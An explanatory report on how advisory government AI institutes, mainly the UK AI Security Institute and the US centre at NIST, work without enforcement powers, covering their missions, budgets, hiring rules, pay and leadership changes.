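# How government AI institutes without enforcement powers build expertise and influence

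## What these institutes are and which powers they lack

Advisory AI institutes are government bodies that test advanced AI systems and report on their risks but have no legal power to demand access to a system, block its release or penalise its developer. Britain and the United States announced the first two in November 2023. The British one, now called the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). The American one is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Department of Commerce's measurement and standards agency. It has been renamed twice and has been called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) since autumn 2026. Japan, Singapore, South Korea and Canada have comparable bodies.

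These institutes mostly test frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The term goes back to the Bletchley Declaration, which governments signed at an AI safety summit in England in November 2023. The declaration applied "frontier" to models that match or exceed the most advanced ones of the day, so a model can lose that status when more capable ones appear. The developers are the companies that train frontier models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

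An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold. Testers might measure whether a model can break into a computer network unaided, or whether it gives a novice usable help towards making a biological weapon. Safeguards are the measures a developer adds to stop a model from helping with harmful requests, such as training it to refuse or running a second program that scans conversations and cuts off dangerous ones. Pre-deployment testing is evaluation by an outside body before the public can use the model, which is useful because the developer can still fix what the testers find. At release, the developer usually publishes a system card, a document it writes itself about the model's tests and risks.

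The AI Security Institute, for example, compared the hacking skills of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, with those of closed models, which stay on the developer's own computers. Two recent Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. Ministers can use such a figure to estimate how long a dangerous skill will stay in the hands of a few companies, and no developer has an obvious reason to produce it.

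### Origins, names and missions

*Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) traces this type of institute to Britain. In April 2023 the British government announced a Foundation Model Taskforce with an initial £100 million (a foundation model is a large general-purpose AI model). By September it was called the Frontier AI Taskforce, and in November, around the time of the Bletchley summit, it became the AI Safety Institute.

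The present name dates from 14 February 2025, when Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, announced it at the Munich Security Conference. According to DSIT's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications: chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. It gained a criminal misuse team, which it shares with the Home Office, and the department said it would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". Kyle said in the same release that the institute's work would not change. Four months earlier, Araujo and colleagues had recorded the complaint that the first institutes specialised too narrowly and might neglect fairness and bias, so the two statements are compatible, since the institute had done little work on bias before the change.

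The United States made a sharper break, at least in tone. Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand* links the original US AI Safety Institute to President Biden's executive order on AI. President Trump revoked Biden's AI directives in his first week back in office, but the institute remained in place until 3 June 2025, when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, he complained of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security". The new centre was to evaluate "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", help industry write voluntary standards, and assess foreign AI systems for backdoors and hostile influence. It was also to represent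 American interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation".

Apart from the rhetoric, the two governments had arrived at much the same list of dangers. The American mission also includes tracking competition with foreign rivals and resisting other countries' rules, neither of which is in the British mission.

The second American renaming changed less. In late September 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" wherever they had written "Artificial Intelligence". According to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’*, the order for now defines the new term as the technologies that federal law already calls artificial intelligence. Researchers, by contrast, use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system far beyond human ability. The mission in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for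 Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* repeats the six tasks Lutnick set in 2025 nearly word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI". The only other visible edit removes the references to NIST's Information Technology Laboratory, which the 2025 text had named as the centre's partner on standards.

### Four powers

A law can give a regulator the power to demand information from a developer, to demand access to a model for testing, to stop or reverse a release, or to impose fines. It can grant any of these powers without the others. The UK institute and the US centre have none of the four. Araujo and colleagues treat the absence of regulatory powers as a defining feature of the first institutes, along with their technical character and their focus on safety.

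Britain's AI institute cannot compel developers to disclose information, so the government has to ask for it. A developer knows how it trained a model, what its own tests showed and what went wrong along the way, and outsiders cannot reconstruct most of this. On 30 November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a committee of MPs that humans must keep control of AI systems. According to 10 Downing Street's *Prime Minister Andy Burnham*, he asked the companies to be "transparent and responsible" and offered them the institute's help with independent evaluation.

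Ministers had suggested something firmer in October, when they said they would look at how serious AI incidents and near misses could be reported. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research body, told ITPro for its article *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* that the plans contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers". Even a reporting duty, she pointed out, might apply only to operators of essential services that suffer an attack, and not to the companies whose models carried it out.

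Access to developers' models is also voluntary. NIST directs the US centre to make "voluntary agreements" with developers, and the UK institute relies on its own access agreements, whose terms vary. A developer that declines to sign breaks no rule. Open-weight models are the exception, because anyone can download them and test them as often as they like. Both institutes have assessed GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, without needing Z.ai's permission. But an institute must ask before it can test a company's unreleased model, even if the company is based in the institute's own country.

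An appeal to developers is again the strongest tool available for influencing releases. In October 2026, Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, told developers "do not release the system" if they cannot adequately control the risks. He cannot enforce this through the institute. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* reports that the government had also rejected a "kill switch", a power to turn off a model in an emergency. The US centre tests models before deployment as part of the administration's wider arrangements, but its stated mission gives it no say over whether they are released.

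An institute cannot fine AI companies because a fine requires a breach of duty, and companies have no duty to disclose information to the institute, give it access to their models or follow its advice. Other authorities can fine an AI company for other reasons. For example, the British data protection regulator can fine a company over how it handles personal data. An institute can at most pass on what it has learned to these authorities.

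The US government adopted this position as policy, and Lutnick presented the centre as a relief from regulation. The UK government seems instead to have let an intention to legislate lapse. According to Mondaq, observers in 2024 expected a dedicated AI bill from the Labour government, but none had appeared by September 2026, under a new prime minister.

Neither body has its own founding statute either, which affects its independence from ministers as much as its leverage over companies. Ministers can rename, redirect or move a body that they set up by decision. On 12 October 2026, the news site The Information reported that the administration planned to transfer three senior officials of the US centre to the White House, which nothing in the centre's legal position would prevent. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* reports that a White House official blamed poor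 coordination with the Commerce Department. The story relied on unnamed officials, and neither the White House nor Commerce had commented when it appeared.

### The European contrast

Unlike these institutes, the European AI Office, part of the European Commission, has a role in enforcement. It opened in early 2024 and, like the institutes, works on AI safety, through a dedicated unit, and evaluates general-purpose models. It also represents the European Union at the institutes' meetings. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models through the Office.

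The Commission has all four powers. It can require a developer to hand over documentation. If the documents are not enough to show whether the developer complies, or if the Commission suspects a large-scale risk, it can evaluate the model and demand technical access to it, including its source code. It can require a developer to reduce a risk, and to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can also fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

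The European AI Office does not run a licensing system. Developers can release a model in Europe without its approval, so a dangerous model could reach the public before the Office had tested it. But if a developer refuses a request from the Office, the refusal can lead to an order and a fine. The institutes in London and Washington have no such powers, so after a refusal they can continue only if the developer has its own reasons to cooperate.

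### Money and staff

Budgets for these institutes are easy to misread, especially the British ones. DSIT's research plans show £66 million for the British institute in what is evidently 2025/26, then £60 million a year from 2026/27 to 2029/30, a small cut in cash terms. The £240 million in DSIT's October 2025 announcement, *£55 billion R&D funding boost to unlock UK breakthroughs*, covers only those last four years. According to a September 2026 column in Mint, the institute "got" £240 million in 2025 and has an annual budget of about £66 million. That wording could lead readers to add the two figures or assume the institute received a windfall.

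In October 2026, ahead of that month's Budget, HM Treasury promised the institute an additional £120 million in *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). The release gives no period for the sum, although it spreads £23 million for another body, the AI Economics Institute, over three years. After the Budget, the trade association techUK listed "another £120m" in *Budget Bytes* (2026), also without a period. Spread evenly over the four years to 2029/30, the money would raise the institute's budget from £60 million to £90 million a year. Over two years, it would double the budget, but only for those two years.

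The US centre's annual funding is given as either $10 million or $15 million, depending on whether a loan is counted. According to the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, Congress appropriated up to $10 million for fiscal year 2026, which ended that September. The centre also received a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund for upgrading government technology, and spread it over 2025 and 2026. Adding half the loan to the appropriation gives $15 million, roughly what the centre had to spend for the year. Because the loan covered only those two years, the higher figure is a poor guide to funding after 2026.

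For fiscal 2027 the administration asked Congress for $27 million for the centre, made up of an $11 million base and $16 million for faster testing of frontier systems, work on Chinese models and assessments of AI progress. IFP estimates that a "limited" centre with basic evaluations and standards would cost $26 million a year, and that doing everything the administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 assigns to the centre would cost $84 million. IFP is campaigning for the larger sum, and its estimate rests partly on conversations with evaluation organisations and on staffing at the UK institute. Even so, the administration needs to explain how the centre can do all the work in the plan on a budget close to IFP's estimate for the limited version.

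| Body | Parent ministry | Legal basis | Latest budget | Staff | Main task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | No statute of its own; a directorate of the ministry | £60m planned for 2026/27, plus £120m over an unstated period | Over 100 technical staff (July 2026) | Evaluating frontier models; research on risks and remedies |
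| US centre (CAISSI) | Department of Commerce, through NIST | No statute of its own; ministerial decision | About $15m in fiscal 2026, loan included; $27m requested for 2027 | About a dozen in 2024; later figure not found | Evaluations for national security risks; voluntary standards |
| Japan AI Safety Institute | Cabinet Office, through its science and technology council | Not found | Not found | Not found | Evaluations; developing standards |
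| Singapore AI Safety Institute (Digital Trust Centre) | Ministry of Digital Development and Information | Government designation of an existing centre, May 2024 | $37m set-up funding in 2022; current figure not found | Not found | Research |
| Korea AI Safety Institute | Ministry of Science and ICT | AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026 | Not found | Not found | Evaluations and research |
| Canadian AI Safety Institute | Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada | Not found | C$50m announced in April 2024, a multi-year sum | Not found | Evaluations and research |

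The British staff figure comes from DSIT's annual report (2026), which also states that the institute has tested more than 30 advanced models. The funding figures and most of the tasks for Japan, Singapore and Canada come from the 2024 survey by Araujo and colleagues, who already called the Japanese budget and Singapore's current funding unclear, so those rows are useful only for orientation. The Korean institute opened after the survey appeared. The table does support a ranking at the top, where the UK institute has several times the funding of the US centre at any recent exchange rate, although nearly all the leading developers are American.

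The institutes also meet through the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its ten founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Not every member had an institute, and the European Union sent a regulator. In December 2025 the members renamed the network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The British and American institutes had already dropped "Safety" from their names.

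### What an institute has instead of powers

An institute without enforcement powers has to be useful enough that developers and governments choose to work with it. It needs staff who can test a frontier model about as well as the developer's own researchers can, but developers want to hire the same people, at salaries that no civil service pays. The staff also need access to the models, which for closed systems requires the developer's consent. Their methods must be sound enough that a sceptical company or a hurried minister cannot easily dismiss the results. For the work to have influence beyond research, someone must then act on the findings, as when a developer repairs a safeguard or a government changes a policy. Documented changes of this kind are the institute's uptake.

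An institute needs people, access to models, methods, and someone to act on its findings, and each of these depends on the ones before it. Good testers can publish little of interest about a model they can't test, and an excellent test protects nobody if no one acts on it. Success at a later stage can also help with an earlier one. A developer that learned something useful from the last round of tests has a reason to agree to the next, and the AI Security Institute advertises "priority access to top models" to job applicants, alongside its funding and computing power.

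## Hiring specialists into government

At AI companies, a sought-after specialist normally goes from application to first day in about one week, according to the Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026). The Commission regulates appointments to the British civil service, where rules to prevent favouritism make that pace almost impossible. Since 2024, the Commission has let the AI Security Institute skip part of the usual procedure. The institute also pays technical staff an allowance that can double their civil service salary, and it recruits some of them from abroad.

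### Fair and open competition

The Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010 requires departments to select staff "on merit on the basis of fair and open competition". Under the Civil Service Commission's *Recruitment Principles 2018*, merit means appointing the best available person, judged against published criteria. The department must advertise the post publicly, let anyone apply and apply the criteria to every candidate in the same way.

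Before the institute can advertise for a machine-learning engineer to test models, the chair of a selection panel must approve the criteria, the timetable, the pay and the other terms. The panel then takes every candidate through the published process and ranks those it considers good enough. The department must make its first offer to the top-ranked candidate, who may have accepted another job by then.

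The department also has limited freedom to outbid other employers. It needs the Commission's approval to pay more than 20 per cent above the advertised salary, because a higher advertised salary might have attracted better candidates. For a post advertised at £85,000, it can pay up to £102,000 without approval.

The AI Security Institute still fills posts through open competition. Its April 2026 advert, *Research Scientist, AISI*, covered three pay levels from £85,000 to £135,000. This range lets the institute settle a candidate's level after the interviews and makes it less likely to run into the 20 per cent limit. According to its careers page, *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI*, applicants for technical posts send a CV and a short statement and take one or two skills assessments, such as a coding test at home. They then have two to four interviews, including a conversation with the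 institute's leadership. These steps would be hard to fit into a week even without a public advert and a ranked list.

### Class approvals

Section 12 of the 2010 Act lets the Civil Service Commission exempt an appointment from competition when the needs of the civil service justify it. The Commission's *Exceptions* lists ten kinds of exemption, including secondments, the return of former civil servants and "highly specialist skills". The institute's published appointments all fall under the exemption for temporary appointments, although the one for specialist skills seems to suit it well. A department can use the temporary exemption when a need is too urgent, or a job too short, for a full competition. The appointment can last up to two years, and the Commission must agree to any extension beyond that.

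Departments can usually approve appointments by exception themselves if both the grade and the salary are below a director's (Civil Service Commission, 2024). Directors are senior officials two ranks below the head of a department, and in March 2018 their minimum salary was £88,000. The institute pays experienced engineers and researchers well above that, so hiring one by exception can require the Commission's approval even if the job is otherwise unlike a director's.

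Normally the department would choose an engineer, write a business case for that person and wait for an answer. A class approval removes the wait because the Commission gives the department a set number of exceptions for a particular kind of role before the department has found anyone to fill it.

DSIT argued that the team had to start work quickly and that the rest of government lacked the skills the team needed. The Commission agreed to a pilot for a small number of recruits. It set conditions on the types of role and on the selection process, which had to include several technical and behavioural interviews. It then monitored the appointments and raised the department's allowance once it had confidence in the institute's reporting.

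The department must regularly report its appointees to the Commission. Every six months the Commission publishes the names, job titles and terms of those with a director's grade or salary. The list for April to September 2025, *Exceptions recorded under class/bulk approvals at and above Pay Band 2* (Civil Service Commission, 2025), contains 33 appointments across government, 15 of them at the institute. Those 15 include the heads of testing and of alignment (research on making AI systems behave as people intend), as well as ordinary software engineers, who are presumably listed because of their pay.

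All 15 recruits had two-year terms. The other 18 people on the list were secondees, most of them lawyers on loan to the competition regulator, so the institute was the only body listed that had used its approvals to take on temporary staff of its own. The list does not separate individual approvals from bulk ones, which the Commission gives for a group of named people, so some of the 33 may have come in under a bulk approval.

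Class approvals probably save time more than they change who gets approved. The Civil Service Commission (2025) recorded 126 requests in 2024–25 to appoint someone by exception at a director's grade or salary. It approved 114 as submitted and 12 in part, and refused none. DSIT could therefore have expected to get most of its specialists approved individually, if the specialists were willing to wait. The Commission's article on the pilot does not include the institute's current hiring time, which would be the obvious test of the scheme.

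Hiring this quickly means that an equally good candidate may never hear of the job. Appointments by exception became a public issue after the general election of July 2024, and departments had to account for theirs. DSIT explained in its *Response* to questions about them that many of its recent exceptions were technical staff for the institute, whose skills the civil service did not have. The Commission reviewed the exceptions that departments had made on their own authority in July and August 2024. It found fewer than usual for a period of that length and was largely satisfied with how departments had handled them, although some appointments lacked a full justification.

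Other bodies now have class approvals too. The Commission issued ten in 2024–25. One let the Ministry of Defence bring in Australians for up to five years to learn how to build and run nuclear-powered submarines, and another let the Central Digital and Data Office borrow digital specialists from outside government. Both cover secondees, so they only loosely resemble the institute's scheme. In January 2026 the Commission said it had extended the approach to other organisations after the pilot's success, but did not name them.

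An engineer who joins by exception gets a temporary appointment. Under the 2018 principles, a department can make such an appointment permanent only at junior administrative and industrial grades. To stay beyond two years, the engineer must get an extension or win an open competition. Extensions are usually granted. In 2024–25 the Commission considered 49 requests at a director's grade or salary, approved 47 at least in part and refused two.

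### Pay and the technical allowance

The AI Security Institute offers specialists a civil service base salary and a technical allowance. Staff receive the allowance with their salary and can spend it as they like. The latest full pay scale is in the institute's *Expression of Interest*, an August 2026 advert for researchers who study how to control AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own.

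| Level | Total pay | Base, April 2026 | Base, August 2026 | Allowance, August 2026 | Employer's pension contribution, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | £65,000–75,000 | Not in the advert | £39,850 | £25,150–35,150 | £11,545 |
| 4 | £85,000–95,000 | £42,495 | £47,355 | £37,645–47,645 | £13,719 |
| 5 | £105,000–115,000 | £55,805 | £61,620 | £43,380–53,380 | £17,851 |
| 6 | £125,000–135,000 | £68,770 | £74,605 | £50,395–60,395 | £21,613 |
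| 7 | £145,000 | Not in the advert | £74,605 | £70,395 | £21,613 |

Specialists at Level 7 receive £70,395 of their £145,000 pay as an allowance, or just under 49 per cent. At lower levels, the allowance can be larger than the salary. At the top of Level 4, it was £52,505 in April, about 55 per cent of total pay, and £47,645 in August, about half.

Total pay did not change at any level for which both scales are available. Base salaries rose 8 to 11 per cent, and the institute cut the allowance by the same number of pounds. Staff still gained a little, because the employer's pension contribution of 28.97 per cent applies only to the base. At Level 6, the extra £5,835 of base salary adds about £1,690 a year to the contribution.

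The employer contributes about £21,600 a year to the pension of someone on £145,000. This would rise to about £42,000 if the allowance were pensionable too. A job at another public employer with the same salary, all of it pensionable, would therefore be worth considerably more.

The April advert for research scientists offers a pension contribution of £24,624, which is 28.97 per cent of the full £85,000 salary, including the allowance. This figure is probably a mistake, because the August advert and the careers page both apply the percentage to base salary. The recruitment system seems to have filled in standard text using the advertised salary, as the same wording appears in an advert for a post without an allowance. For a recruit on the April base salary of £42,495, the correct contribution would have been about £12,300.

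Even with the allowance, the AI Security Institute regards its pay as a problem. In July 2026 it advertised a job devoted almost entirely to pay, with a salary of £44,620 and no technical allowance. *AISI Pay and Reward Lead* describes a labour market that "looks very different from most of the Civil Service" and lists "non-standard reward approaches" among the things the recruit would help to develop. According to the advert, this work is a top priority for the institute's director and chief technical officer.

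The advert gives no figure for the gap between the institute's pay and developers' pay. Salary is also only part of the comparison, because developers can offer company shares, which a government department cannot. An engineer who expects those shares to rise may give up far more by joining the institute than the difference in salary.

### Nationality and security clearance

A specialist who accepts an offer cannot start until background checks are done. Everyone needs a criminal record check and the Baseline Personnel Security Standard, the basic check on people who work with government assets. Some posts also require national security vetting, which considers the candidate's history in Britain.

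According to its careers page in November 2026, the institute can hire people of almost any nationality for technical roles, such as testing unreleased models, and sponsor their visas. Applicants for other roles, such as running pay policy, must meet the ordinary civil service nationality rules, for example through Commonwealth citizenship, indefinite leave to remain in Britain or settled status under the scheme for European Union citizens.

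Vetting excludes some candidates who meet the nationality rules, because they have not lived in Britain long enough. A counter-terrorist check or the next level up, security clearance, usually requires at least two years of recent residence in Britain. Developed vetting, for the most sensitive work, usually requires ten. A researcher who moves from San Francisco to London for the job would have to wait about two years to qualify for the lower levels, which is as long as a temporary appointment lasts.

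Not every post requires vetting, and the institute flags higher requirements in individual adverts. But in its August advert the institute states a "strong preference" for people who are eligible for the counter-terrorist check, so a recent arrival may be at a disadvantage even when the job is formally open to them. This matters more for the institute than for most departments because many of the leading developers, and therefore many of the people who have worked on frontier models, are in the United States.

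The institute is also less consistently open to foreign specialists than its careers page suggests. In its April campaign for research scientists, plainly a technical role, it applied the ordinary nationality rules and offered no visa sponsorship. Canadians met the nationality rules but needed an existing right to work in Britain, and most Americans were ineligible. Either the institute relaxed its policy during 2026 or some campaigns depart from it, so the individual advert is a safer guide for foreign applicants than the careers page.

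### Hiring at the US centre

The US centre, CAISI, relies on direct-hire authority, which lets a federal agency that is short of qualified applicants appoint them without the usual scoring and ranking. CAISI's *Member of Technical Staff, Frontier Assessment* refers to occupations for which NIST has "a severe shortage of candidates". CAISI has used the same authority to look for specialists in the hacking abilities of AI models and for a social scientist to manage partnerships with developers.

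Direct hire leaves many federal formalities in place. Résumés can be no longer than two pages, and reviewers ignore anything beyond that. The frontier assessment job involves inventing new evaluations, comparing American and foreign models and briefing officials, but its basic requirements are the same as for other federal IT jobs. Applicants need experience that shows attention to detail, customer service, oral communication and problem solving. These criteria would do little to distinguish a good model evaluator from a good network administrator, so the centre has to assess evaluation skills in other ways.

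Recruits must also agree to drug testing and file a confidential financial disclosure. The disclosure matters because a recruit from an AI developer may own shares in a company whose models the centre tests.

The best available guide to pay at the centre is an advert for another part of NIST. *Applied AI Technical Lead & Strategic Analyst* (2026) offered between $121,785 and $187,093 for a Level IV post in NIST's Information Technology Laboratory. The centre can probably pay more than that, because a CAISI advert for researchers on the security of AI agents also mentions a more senior band, ZP-V. At $1.30 to the pound, the UK institute's top salary of £145,000 would be about $188,500, nearly the same as the top of the NIST range. If that range also applies at the centre, neither government has a clear salary advantage in hiring an experienced specialist.

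Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told a House committee in July 2026 that people able to test models could easily earn more in the private sector. According to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*, he wanted the centre to recruit talented people for "tours of duty", or short periods of public service. Britain's two-year appointments are similar. This arrangement suits specialists who would accept lower pay for a while but not for a career, but the centre has to replace each one who leaves.

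The centre can also get help from people it does not employ. ExecutiveGov's *NIST's CAISI Seeks Partners to Advance AI Action Plan Priorities* reported in December 2025 that NIST planned to engage experts as guest researchers and through collaborations with non-profit organisations, alongside ordinary federal hiring. NIST's Professional Research Experience Program also places researchers in its laboratories through universities. George Washington University advertised one such post, NIST's *PREP Research Associate* (2026), for a scientist to work on AI in cybersecurity and critical infrastructure. The post was not specifically for the centre, but the programme lets NIST add AI researchers without hiring each of them through federal recruitment.

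Foreign specialists have fewer chances of a government job in Washington than in London. Federal civil service jobs are generally open only to American citizens and nationals. A job-board copy of NIST's advert for an *AI Standards Architect* at the centre is labelled "U.S. Citizen Only", although the label is the job board's and may not match NIST's wording. If the usual rule applies, the centre cannot employ the many foreign researchers who work for American AI companies, even those who live nearby and know the models well.

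### Attractions other than pay

Both institutes present the work itself as a reason to join. These claims come from recruitment material and deserve some caution, but a few can be compared with what is known about the institutes or with what a developer offers.

The most distinctive attraction for recruits is the UK institute's promise of "pre-release access to multiple frontier models". A researcher at OpenAI can work on OpenAI's unreleased models but not on Anthropic's or Google DeepMind's. At the institute, the same person might test models from several companies within a few months. The number of models the institute has already tested gives some support to this claim.

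The same advert promises "ample compute", meaning enough computing power for research. That could attract academics, who often have to ration their experiments. It is unlikely to tempt someone away from a company that trains frontier models, because training a model takes far more computing power than testing one.

The institute promotes its mission to recruits by calling itself "the world's largest and best-funded team" devoted to understanding the risks of advanced AI. It is much better funded than its American counterpart, but developers have their own safety teams, and the advert gives no figures for them. The institute also promises "direct influence on how frontier AI is governed" and direct lines to the prime minister's office. That influence matters to a specialist only if ministers and developers act on the institute's findings.

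Researchers also want to be able to publish, since they build a reputation outside their employer through papers. The institute offers "opportunities to publish" and freedom from product pressure. The freedom from product pressure is credible because the institute has no product to sell. But "opportunities to publish" is a weaker offer than a right to publish, and the institute does not explain in its adverts who decides when a paper can appear.

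The US centre makes a narrower pitch to recruits. The CAISI advert for cyber specialists emphasises work with developers and the national security community, and NIST's *Apply on USAJobs* invites a research scientist to join a "small, high-powered group". A newcomer to a small team can get important work early, but has fewer colleagues to share it with.

According to the UK institute's April advert, its team includes senior researchers from Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI, so the offer has evidently persuaded some people to leave developers. The careers page also includes praise from two insiders, a chief scientist and a research director, who are both now listed as "former". The offer probably appeals most to specialists at universities and non-profits, who may gain a better salary and better access to unreleased models. Developers' staff would usually have to accept less money and computing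 power in return for a view across several companies and a role in government.

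## Keeping specialists and leaders

When an evaluator leaves, an institute keeps the test code and reports but loses much of what that person knew about using them. Suppose a model fails a hacking exercise. An experienced tester may see within minutes that a misconfigured machine blocked an attack that would otherwise have succeeded. A successor with the same code may record the result as a real failure, and the institute would then understate the danger. Written instructions help, but they don't cover every oddity of a test system.

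Developers' trust in an institute also depends on who works there. A developer's staff will probably show more of an unreleased model to outside testers who have kept their secrets before. A replacement has to earn that trust and, for sensitive work, may also have to wait for security clearance.

### Why people leave

Some specialists leave because their contracts end. The UK institute hired 15 specialists by exception in mid-2025, and they will leave within a few months of each other in 2027 unless they get extensions or permanent posts. Their departure could reduce the institute's technical staff by up to 15 per cent.

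Pay probably becomes a stronger reason to leave as people become more senior. An AI developer can keep raising a valued researcher's pay, whereas the AI Security Institute's specialist scale stops at £145,000. Even promotion to director may not bring a raise. The director earns between £100,000 and £162,500, according to *Director AISI*, the institute's June 2026 job advert. A director starting at the bottom of that range would earn £45,000 less than the best-paid specialists, and a larger pension contribution would make up only about £7,400 of the difference.

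Specialists who have tested several companies' unreleased models are also attractive to those companies. The pay specialist the AI Security Institute sought in July 2026 would also work on retention, coordinate individual pay cases for senior staff and compare the institute's pay with the market. An employer needs this work when its staff receive outside offers. The institute described the people it wanted to recruit and keep as "globally scarce talent".

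A change of mission can drive out people who joined for the old one. It is unclear whether anyone resigned over the new names and missions of 2025.

Neither institute appears to publish a turnover rate, so outsiders cannot tell which of these causes matters most. The UK institute had about 200 staff in June 2026, including those in policy and operations, but headcounts are a poor substitute for turnover rates. An institute that hires 60 people and loses 20 grows by as much as one that hires 40 and loses nobody.

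### Leadership of the US centre

Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of what was then the US AI Safety Institute, left on 5 February 2025, about a year after her appointment. She had overseen the agreements that let the institute test OpenAI's and Anthropic's models before release. Trump had returned to office 16 days earlier, but Kelly did not give a political reason for leaving. According to Insurance Journal (2025), she announced her departure on LinkedIn and expressed confidence in the institute's future.

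Two weeks later, the institute's staff faced dismissal. In *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration’s reported targeting of standards agency*, Meyer (2025) relayed reports that the administration was about to fire up to 500 of NIST's roughly 3,400 employees. It was reportedly targeting employees on probation, which usually lasts a year in federal agencies. Most of the institute's staff were still on probation because the institute was so new. The cuts could therefore have removed most of the government's model testers, regardless of skill, while sparing long-serving staff elsewhere in NIST. NIST's director, Laurie Locascio, had also left at the start of the year to lead the American National Standards Institute, so neither NIST nor the AI institute had a permanent head to resist the cuts.

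Lawfare, a legal and security policy site, described the threat to the institute as less surprising than the threat to NIST's other work, because Biden had set up the institute to serve his risk-focused approach to AI. Meyer's article appeared before any dismissals, and it is unclear how many of the institute's staff lost their jobs. Paul Christiano, a prominent specialist who once led OpenAI's work on model alignment, was still the centre's head of AI safety in July 2026, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

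In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, to lead the centre and replaced him within days. Accounts differ on whether he had started. Transformer reported that the White House removed him four days into the job. Mitchell (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* that he was still onboarding when the department selected Chris Fall instead. Both could be right, since officials may still be onboarding in their first days in a post.

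The reason for Burns's removal is also in dispute. A Commerce official told Mitchell only that the department had decided to move in a different direction. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* repeats a Washington Post report that officials asked Burns to resign after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic. Anthropic was then in a public dispute with the administration because it had refused the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology. That dispute makes the Post's explanation plausible.

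Fall had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term. He lasted about three months at the centre, and Commerce confirmed his resignation on 20 July 2026. A Commerce official then claimed that the appointment had always been temporary, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Yet the department had introduced Fall as "the next Director" in April, and it did not mention a limited term in its statement to Mitchell. Quartz (2026), citing Reuters, reported that officials gave no reason for his departure.

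In an August letter to Lutnick, Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee that deals with the Chinese Communist Party, cited public reporting that the White House had "abruptly ousted" both Burns and Fall (Khanna, 2026). But earlier in the letter he wrote that Fall had resigned, and he offered no evidence of his own that anyone forced Fall out. The case that the White House removed Burns is much stronger.

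Arvind Raman, who had become director of NIST three weeks before Fall resigned, took over as acting director of the centre. Commerce expected to name a permanent director within weeks, but on 8 November, Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) reported that the centre still did not have one. It also reported that staff had left, without saying how many. Raman also runs all of NIST, and a developer negotiating with the centre cannot know whether his successor will want the same things.

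The centre is also small enough for a few departures to matter. Transformer reported that the UK institute had more than three times as many staff. The institute had about 200 people in London, so the centre would have fewer than 70, or about half that if the comparison covers only technical staff. Moving three senior officials to the White House, as planned, would therefore remove a noticeable share of the centre's experience.

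Some members of Congress want to write the centre into law, which Transformer suggests might give it the stability to attract more talent. A statute would make the centre harder to abolish but would not by itself stop an administration from replacing the director every few months.

### Leadership of the UK institute

The UK institute has changed leaders too, but its best-known former leaders have stayed close to it. Its founding director, Ollie Ilott, was promoted in 2025 to interim director general for AI at DSIT. Adam Beaumont, formerly the chief AI officer of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, replaced him, according to Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*. In August 2026 Ilott moved again, to lead the AI Taskforce in the new Office for Prime Minister and Cabinet, according to Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce*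 (2026), so the institute now has a former colleague near the prime minister.

Beaumont served as interim director of the AI Security Institute for about 11 months. In June 2026 the institute advertised for two permanent leaders of equal standing. The director would lead on policy, national security and operations, and the Chief Research Officer would lead on scientific direction. They would share responsibility for strategy, delivery and reputation. According to the institute's *Chief Research Officer* advert, the research lead would also decide where the institute could have the greatest influence.

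With two leaders, the institute does not need one person who can both brief ministers on national security and win the respect of researchers. Candidates for director did not need to be AI experts if they could show that they learned technical subjects quickly. If one leader leaves, the other can keep the institute running. The institute expects its director to stay for at least three years, although according to the job advert this does not bind either side.

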